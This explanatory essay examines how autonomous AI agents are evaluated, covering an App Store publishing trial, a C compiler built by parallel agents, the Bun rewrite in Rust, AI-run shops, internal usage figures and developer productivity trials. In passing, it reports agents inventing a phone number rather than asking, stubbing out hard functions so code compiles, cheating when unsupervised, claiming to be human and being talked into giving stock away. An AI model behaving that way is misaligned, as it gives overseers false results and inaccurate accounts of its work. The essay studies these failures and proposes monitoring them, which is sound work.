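Reporting success and the number of questions side by side is more useful. Pu and colleagues varied how willing Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to ask questions by describing the user differently. When the instructions described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and its average partial score rose by 16.7 points. When they described a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and its score rose by 25.6 points. The additional 142 questions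 added less than half as many points per question as the first 124.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a question takes the office manager two minutes and a wrong guess means an hour of extra work, the agent should ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above about 3%. If the mistake would end up in a tax return, the agent should ask even when the chance is much smaller. The agent should choose the wording of a column heading itself, because anyone can change it in seconds.

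An evaluator should also record whether the agent could have found the answer to its question without asking. An agent that asks for the name of the accounting program when it is in the documentation makes the office manager do part of the work. But even a good human contractor would have to ask whether the accountants want cancelled invoices if only the office manager knows.

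## Single long projects carried out in the real world

Some evaluators have given an agent one long project in the outside world, such as publishing an app or running a shop, rather than in a setting that researchers have built, and then studied what it did. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. The project would usually take a person days or weeks and involves real users, services or companies. People may help when the agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability under test. The definition is loose enough to include a compiler that Claude agents wrote in a sealed computing environment, because that was a single long task with human help and a detailed account of how the agents worked.

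### Scores that are too high or too low

Kapoor and colleagues worry that training on benchmark-like tasks inflates scores, but they argue that benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent capable of a task may fail because a CAPTCHA blocks it or a button doesn't respond. Nobody is there to help in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, whereas in a single project a person can solve the CAPTCHA in a few seconds and let the agent continue.

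Cost also leads benchmark designers to choose smaller tasks and budgets, so they may miss what an agent could do with more money. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on one attempt at one task. At that price, a benchmark of 100 tasks with three attempts at each would cost $300,000 per model.

Open-world evaluations also have a different purpose. A buyer can use an average over many tasks to judge what to expect from an agent. Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can do under favorable conditions, because abilities that are rare and expensive today may soon be common. For example, if an agent gets even one app into Apple's App Store, Apple has enough reason to prepare for thousands of submissions, whatever the agent's success rate.

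### An app for the App Store

In the first of a planned series of evaluations called CRUX, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and get it published. They kept the programming easy because they were more interested in the paperwork. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's questionnaires and deal with any objections from its reviewers.

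The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw. It had almost complete control of a virtual Mac, along with accounts at Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The setup took about eight hours of work and $50. The team then did two practice runs, stopping before the submission to Apple, and fixed the faults they found. They told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. They thought that disclosing the evaluation does little harm when testing ability, because knowing about a test doesn't enable an agent to do something it otherwise couldn't.

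The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. Development and submission cost $25, and the agent spent nearly all of the remaining $975 or so checking whether Apple had replied. It checked every five minutes, about 2,900 times in total, at an average of 34 cents per check. At OpenClaw's default of one check every half hour, the wait would have cost about $160.

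People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or the test setup. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks in sensitive security dialogs, and OpenClaw crashed once and had to be restarted. The fifth was avoidable. The agent could no longer find the login details it had received for the Apple account and asked for help. When a team member suggested reusing the earlier details, the agent found a stored access key and used that instead. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a failure of memory rather than a missing ability. But an agent that works alone for ten days has to remember where things are, so the distinction matters less for autonomy than for their question about the upper limit of what agents can do.

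The logs also showed a mistake that nobody had noticed during the run. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking the team. This counted as zero interventions, although the agent should have asked. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their own instructions encouraged this, because they had told the agent that they were counting its requests for help.

Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by passing the status checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

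The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval is therefore weak evidence of quality. Since the reviewers raised no objections, the trial also didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

### What evaluators should report

Kapoor and colleagues recommend practice runs for all such evaluations and want evaluators to report the cost, because agents often get further with a larger budget. They also ask evaluators to publish the logs so that outsiders can check whether they support the conclusions, since nobody can repeat a run exactly. Logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a careful reading will miss things. A second AI model should therefore watch the agent during the run and raise an alarm if, for example, it enters an invented phone number.

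Evaluators should also state which ability they are testing and what a success would mean. Kapoor and colleagues think the lack of such a statement explains much of the disagreement about the C compiler. Admirers were impressed that months of expert work had been completed in days, while critics objected that no professional would use the program.

### A compiler with an answer key

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can carry out. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch, without internet access. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line program can compile the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and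 it passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections of compiler tests.

Carlini left the programming to the agents and spent most of his effort on their working environment, including the tests. Whenever an agent finished a job, a loop started a new session in which the agent picked another job. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could fix a different one. Linux, however, was a single enormous test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

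The task was too big to divide among the agents until Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, for comparison. He wrote a program that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault had to be connected with the remainder, so each agent could search a different set of files.

The compiler still has serious weaknesses. On ordinary PCs, Linux needs start-up code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for it, so GCC compiles that code instead. The compiler's programs are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems, with little success. Users complained that the compiler failed on "hello world", the traditional first program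 for beginners, unless they changed the setup.

Gaps in the tests did not cause all of these faults. Efficiency, for example, is easy to measure, and one agent had the job of improving it. An exact target makes it possible to see what is missing, but the agents still have to be capable of reaching it.

Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created some of the most widely used compiler software, was generally impressed by the code, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. Lattner expects AI to take over much of the work of rewriting and translating existing programs, which would make design and judgment more important for people.

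### Half a million lines in eleven days

A much larger translation followed in May, when the creator of Bun used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite it in Rust (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. It has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to free memory themselves. Forgetting to free memory, or freeing it twice, had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust can free memory automatically and rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner wanted a Rust version that behaved the same as the old one, and he could check this with Bun's existing tests, which work with either version because they are written in a third language. On one Linux system there are 60,624 tests,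 with almost 1.4 million individual checks.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical pieces of Zig, and had it write a guide based on the discussion. After a trial with three files, he started on all 1,448, with up to 64 agents working at once. One agent translated a file, two others, given the new code but not the first agent's reasoning, looked for faults, and another corrected them. The first complete translation didn't run and produced about 16,000 error messages, which served as the agents' task list. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed every test on all platforms. On the Bun website, Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000.

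Sumner spent most of those days watching the agents. Two minutes into the full translation, they started undoing each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when they had to get the code to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He usually fixed a problem and prevented similar ones by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself.

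The rewrite introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed. In one case, nobody replaced a temporary value that an agent had filled in, so Bun could store only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The Bun team has since fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Anthropic has used it in its programming tool Claude Code since June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code.

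### A shop without an answer key

A year before the Bun port, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products and to avoid going bankrupt. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler. Neither company disclosed the experiment's cost.

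The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but it ran the shop poorly. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only said it would consider the request. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told some customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

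The shop lost money. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the companies switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before promising anything.

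A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Wall Street Journal journalists tested the shop in their newsroom and persuaded the agent to give its stock away. It could not buy anything without human approval, and Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of help, including help getting out of awkward situations with customers.

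In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, with a Claude-based agent as manager. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. The agent advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

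A visitor quoted in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) failed to talk the agent into a cheaper hoodie, so the agent may have been harder to manipulate than its predecessors. According to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), the shop had not yet made a profit in late April, as one would expect of a new shop. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had grown into several AI-run stores and cafes by June, though this growth is not evidence that they are profitable.

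### Why half a million lines were easier than a fridge

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours (36 working months). Kwa and colleagues did not expect models to reach a time horizon of even one month before mid-2028. Judged by human working time, the port was therefore far beyond what an agent should have managed in May 2026, whereas deciding whether to sell six cans for $100 takes a person a few seconds.

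But the port was also easy to divide. The 6,000 hours come to about four hours for each of the 1,448 files, and the old code showed exactly what each new file had to do. If an agent got something wrong, a reviewing agent, the Rust compiler or a test would probably catch it. Some problems involved many files at once, but no agent had to keep the whole of Bun in mind.

The shop had no equivalent of the old code. Nobody could look up the right price for a metal cube, and a bad discount didn't produce an error message. The loss appeared later in the accounts, mixed with the results of many other decisions. The agent also had to please its customers without giving in to them, and they kept changing tactics, first asking for discounts and later proposing deals involving gold bars and onion contracts.

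Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar project in which an engineer at Cloudflare, an internet company, used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular framework for websites, in about a week for $1,100. The existing Next.js tests again supplied much of the specification.

The comparison is not controlled, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran the first shop, was much weaker than the model that translated Bun, and the shop's later models did better. The shop's customers were also trying to trick the agent, a problem that didn't arise in translating Zig code. A cleaner test would give the same model a program to translate with and without its tests. Still, the port and the shop differ so much in human working time that length alone cannot explain which one went better.

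### One run and no control group

A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations cannot rank agents reliably, and suggest reporting the success rate over several attempts where the budget allows. Carlini's evidence is somewhat better than a single run because he had given the same project to earlier models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

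Anthropic or its employees ran the compiler project and the Bun port and helped run the shop, always with Anthropic's own models. They chose the projects and could have left failures unreported. The first shop report is unflattering, which counts in Anthropic's favor, and the compiler's code is public, so outsiders could find its faults. But nobody outside can examine a failed project that was never announced, so the published projects may still be a biased selection.

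None of the projects had a human control group either. Sumner's figure of three engineers is an estimate, and nobody gave a person the same fridge and persistent customers. A new shopkeeper surrounded by colleagues asking for favors might also lose money in the first month. The missing control group matters a great deal for any claim that an agent can replace a shop manager or a team of engineers, though not for a warning to Apple about automatic submissions.

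Human help is hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in the compiler project as monitoring, but 16 agents were stuck until Carlini had the idea of using GCC, and counting interventions would not show how much that idea helped. In another project Kapoor and colleagues describe, two agents had to train a model to work like a general-purpose computer. Both failed and cheated when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

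Recording people's hours as well as their interventions would better show how much human work a project took. In the App Store trial, the setup took about ten times as long as the agent's 45 minutes of work, so a developer with a single app might have saved little time, but a spammer submitting many apps would need to do the setup only once. Sumner's eleven days on the port, even if all counted as human help, are about 1.5% of the roughly 750 working days he thinks three engineers would have needed.

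## Records of agents at work and trials with developers

The App Store trial and the Bun port each show what agents did once, on a hand-picked project. Companies that use agents every day have records of many tasks, most of which were not chosen for a study. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published figures on how much of their own staff's work agents can do.

### What usage records add and leave out

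Usage records capture many working conditions that benchmark designers struggle to reproduce. The requests come from people who need the results. The agent works on a company's real code, including its faults and odd conventions, and the person who made the request decides whether the work is good enough.

However, the tasks change from month to month, so a newer model never faces quite the same set as an older one. Nobody does the same tasks without an agent for comparison. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may do themselves the ones they expect it to get wrong or that take longer to explain than to do.

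Records of requests also don't show whether the agent completed the tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest among people who aren't software developers. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold.

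That share would rise if people simply used Codex more. If one request in 100 is for such a long task, someone who makes 10 requests has about a 10% chance of including one, and someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance. The share also doesn't measure how many of these long tasks Codex finished.

### Tasks finished without help

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded at tasks its research staff gave them. An AI classifier reviewed the tasks and counted only those whose outcome it could determine. OpenAI grouped these by the estimated time a person would need and left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

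Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a task could count as a success even if a person helped. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, gives the share of tasks that agents completed without any intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
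|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI had updated its method since September, so these numbers do not continue the earlier series.

The way OpenAI handled unclear outcomes in September shows how much such a rate can depend on the classifier. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks. Failures may leave clearer evidence than successes, because a dissatisfied researcher complains while a satisfied one may just move on. If the classifier can confirm 30 of the 60 successes and 36 of the 40 failures, and the unclear outcomes are left out, the reported success rate will be 45%. Leaving out unclear outcomes can also make the rate too high, since vague requests are the hardest to judge and probably the hardest to fulfil.

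A classifier can also miss faults that appear later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If a researcher finds such a mistake a week later, the session may still look like a success.

Finally, how often users intervene depends on both what the agent can do alone and how often they let it try. A researcher who has a new idea halfway through a task and passes it on to the agent has intervened, even if the agent would have managed without it. A busy colleague with the same agent might not have looked at the work until it was finished.

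### From 79% to 25%

The rates differ greatly between kinds of work, which the overall figures don't show. OpenAI gives rates for three of the tasks below. TechRadar and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), report the others.

| Work | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
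| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

In a training run, a model learns from data using many computers at once, and somebody has to watch the run for problems. Inference and serving code runs the finished model for users. The monitoring and inference figures cover 1 August to 18 October.

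Agents do best when they have to produce an answer, a summary or a warning, and worst when they have to build something that must work as part of a larger system. METR's time horizons are longest in software, but agents failed or needed help with three quarters of the inference code. So even within software, a good benchmark score doesn't mean that agents will do equally well at every kind of work.

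Human time may also be a misleading measure of difficulty for some of these tasks. Someone who watches a training run for four hours may spend only a few minutes making decisions and most of the time waiting for something to go wrong, while four hours of writing inference code could involve hundreds of decisions.

Some independent evidence supports the high score on technical questions. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were posting fewer requests for help in one of its main internal support channels, and that it knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up those requests. Several teams had seen fewer people at the office hours where they helped colleagues with failing experiments, and one team had stopped holding them.

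### When people delegate different work

OpenAI cautions that the rise from 23% to 46% is not purely an improvement in the models, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Success rates differ enough between kinds of work that this effect could be large. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed at 79% of tasks, and inference code, where they succeed at 25%. Raising monitoring's share of the tasks from 10% to 39% would then raise the overall success rate from about 30% to about 46% without any improvement in the agents.

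The mix of work appears to have shifted in this direction. In January, most of the text that agents produced for OpenAI's researchers was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, but OpenAI singles out technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Text volume is only a rough guide to the number of tasks, and the mix within the two-to-four-hour group may have changed less.

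Delegating harder tasks can also lower an agent's success rate. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over the year. If people give a better agent harder work of the same length, its success rate will rise less than its ability does. To separate the change in ability from the change in difficulty, OpenAI could give the March and October models the same sample of past requests, but it would have to restore the code and data to their state when each request was made.

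The researchers have less time to watch each agent than they used to. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as long as before. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once during their daily peak. Nobody can follow four agents closely, so much of this work must have gone unobserved. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, which would pay for 16 hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour.

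People still decide what the agents should work on. In September, high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. Researchers told OpenAI that people had supplied all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Their accounts of GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, were more mixed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). One researcher credited Codex with important insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. These useful contributions came from conversations, so a measure of unaided work would not count them.

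### Shares of different totals

Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it represents, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

This 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI's figure is a share of the tasks that people gave to agents, while Anthropic's is a share of all the research work, including what people kept for themselves. If a company delegated only its easiest 5% of work, agents might succeed at nearly all of it and still lead less than 5% of the total. Anthropic's figure also counts work that Claude leads, whereas OpenAI's counts tasks that agents complete without intervention. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude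 finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs and tests it, and then asks an engineer whether to put the repair into use. Claude leads that task but doesn't complete it without intervention, because it needs one approval.

Google published its figures when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and research as a whole has not become significantly faster. Google also released a chart of how success on internal tasks varies with their length. The chart covers only one period, so it cannot be used to measure the rate of improvement.

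### Naam's nine and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the data from Google and OpenAI to argue that benchmarks badly mislead people about what AI can do at work. He estimates that models at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. His estimate for OpenAI is 16 minutes, which is longer than OpenAI's own figures imply because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

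He then uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80% time horizons of the same companies' models on METR's scale. In the past, a model's 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on this index. He estimates roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the figures above for those companies.

Naam also compares the records with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. *AI 2027* overestimates real task lengths by more than a hundredfold, but it is a scenario rather than a measurement, and its creators have since revised their forecasts. The gap between the records and METR's scale matters more because many people treat that scale as a description of current ability.

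### Where a factor of 33 could come from

OpenAI's two published groups allow a rough check of Naam's 16 minutes. If we assume that tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, then October's success rates of 46% and 35% give a β of 0.46 in METR's formula, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 13 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation extrapolates to tasks far shorter than those it uses and doesn't adjust for bad requests, but it shows that Naam's figure is plausible.

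The largest uncertainty is whose working time the estimates describe. METR measures how long capable outsiders take. In September, OpenAI described its estimates only as the time "a human would take", which could mean an outsider or a researcher who knows the code. When METR compared outside contractors with maintainers on its own repository, the contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer, or 80 minutes on average. If OpenAI's estimates are for insiders, a 16-minute task might take an outsider 96 minutes, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 5.5. For Google, it would shrink from a factor of 41 to about 4.

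Naam points out that METR put this difference at up to tenfold, so it cannot account for the whole gap. It could still account for most of it. METR compared only four jobs, but they took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, which is the right range. If OpenAI's estimates already describe outsiders, no correction is needed.

Errors in the estimated times could also matter, as they did for SWE-bench Verified. But part of the error there arose because the estimates assumed an engineer who already knew the code, so correcting for both the estimation errors and familiarity with the code would count the same effect twice.

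Even if the estimates are right on average, random errors put some hard tasks in the short group and some easy ones in the long group. Success then appears to fall more slowly with length than it really does. This hardly changes a 50% horizon within the range of measured task lengths, but it shortens the 80% horizon. If β were 0.6, as on METR's tasks, and the 50% horizon stayed the same, OpenAI's 80% horizon would be 27 minutes instead of 16.

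Impossible requests have a similar effect. If one request in ten fails whatever the agent does, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Removing a tenth of the requests from OpenAI's two groups, all of them failures, would raise the 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes, and removing a fifth would raise it to 44 minutes. Naam has already tried to correct for impossible requests in OpenAI's data, so readers should not adjust his 16 minutes for them again.

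Naam's correction for ambiguous requests is debatable. Failures caused by impossible requests or broken tools reveal little about an agent, because no engineer could succeed in those cases either. But a good assistant can often resolve an ambiguity by looking around or asking, so leaving out ambiguous requests makes the test too easy if the aim is to find out how agents cope with real requests.

His benchmark figure is also uncertain. Compared with Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours on METR's own chart, the gap is a factor of 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google. Newer models are probably better than Mythos Preview, so the true factors are likely somewhat higher. But the estimate describes the best model, and OpenAI's staff may use several. EconoTimes partly attributes the growth in spending to shifts to more expensive models, which suggests that some of the work went to cheaper ones.

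The way tasks were chosen could have widened or narrowed the gap. METR chose tasks that a program can score, which favours agents. OpenAI's researchers presumably chose tasks they thought an agent could do, which also favours agents, and they know their agents' weaknesses better than a benchmark designer does. If they had delegated a random sample of their work, the success rate might have been much lower and the gap wider.

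Depending on the insider correction and which benchmark figure is used, the gap for OpenAI could be anywhere from 2.5-fold (4 hours against 96 minutes) to Naam's 33-fold. Even with a 2.5-fold gap, an office would be unwise to plan its work around METR's chart. The 33-fold gap would require OpenAI's estimates to describe outsiders, and OpenAI could settle this by timing both insiders and outsiders on a few dozen of the tasks.

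### Fast growth at 50%, slow growth at 80%

Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on the 80% standard. Repeating the calculation with OpenAI's March figures shows how much:

| | March | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The length of task that agents complete alone doubled about every five months by the first measure, but would take over a year and a half to double by the second. Five months is shorter than the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper and longer than the most recent one of 3.6 months. Both rows come from the same four percentages, and a change in what researchers delegated could have affected either.

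The 50% figures are more reliable because they are much closer to the lengths of the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the 80% figures should grow slowly if many failures have nothing to do with task length. A better model completes more long tasks, but it still fails when a request is hopeless, a tool is broken or the researcher wanted something they never mentioned. These failures make up a larger share as others become rarer.

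The 80% horizon is the better measure for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, whatever causes the failures. But it is the worse choice for forecasting how fast models will improve, because better models cannot remove all of those failures.

### Developers who were slower with AI

Usage records cannot show how long the work would have taken without an agent. To measure the difference, METR ran a randomized trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. With enough tasks, those in the two groups should be about equally hard, so a difference in completion time can be attributed to AI.

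The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

This result is outdated as evidence about current agents. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on code they knew well, where an assistant can help least. METR now believes newer models speed developers up.

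The developers' misjudgement still matters because surveys depend on the same kind of impression. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These answers leave little doubt that the researchers value their agents, but the 2025 trial is a reason not to convert the answers into hours saved.

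### Developers who would not work without AI

When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models, some developers declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February. Others took part but, for the same reason, held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do by hand. The first trial had mostly avoided this problem.

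A trial makes AI look less useful than it is if developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference on the other five. With AI, all ten take 15 hours instead of 20, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial will find no saving, even though its random assignment worked.

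Usage records can have the opposite bias from METR's follow-up, in which tasks that suit agents appeared too rarely. Researchers at OpenAI are most likely to delegate those tasks, so the company's records contain too many of them. Neither study can show how agents would do on a random sample of a developer's work, and as agents improve, it will get harder to find people willing to work without them on half their tasks.

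METR's second problem was that many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three tasks together and finishes them all after 90 minutes, and each would have taken an hour without AI. The trial records 90 minutes for each task, a 50% slowdown, although the developer did three hours' work in an hour and a half.

For these reasons, METR considers the raw results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than what it measured. It is looking for other methods, including automatically analysing coding agents' transcripts. Transcript analysis would have the same weakness as usage records, since someone or something has to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent. Another option is to assign whole weeks, instead of single tasks, to be worked with or without AI and compare how much people get done, though developers might be even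 less willing to give up AI for a week.

### Faster work and unsupervised work

Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure autonomy. Suppose a programmer needs three hours to repair the export for the accountants. An agent's first attempt has the wrong separators and no tax lines, but the programmer can fix both in half an hour. The work is then six times as fast, although the agent did not complete it alone. Another agent might deliver a file that needs no changes, but if the programmer spends three hours checking it against the accountants' books, the agent has saved no time, even though it needed no help.

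The speed of a whole project also depends on the work that agents don't do. If agents take over tasks that fill 10 of a researcher's 40 hours, and checking takes no time, a week's work still takes 30 hours, a speed-up of a third, however long the agents can work alone. In its September report, OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. This is consistent with Google's finding that parts of its research are automated but the whole is not much faster.

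A company's rate of progress is an even less direct measure of its agents' autonomy. In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Rundown AI notes that METR measured performance on clearly defined tasks. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

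That explanation is open to dispute, because METR could not run a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the faster progress. They leave open how much AI contributed.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from the same number puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. Inferring autonomy from the speedup requires an extra assumption, because Anthropic could double its pace even if a researcher had to check and repair every result, as long as this took much less time than doing the work. The 1.9 figure doesn't distinguish that case from one in which the agents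 need no checking.
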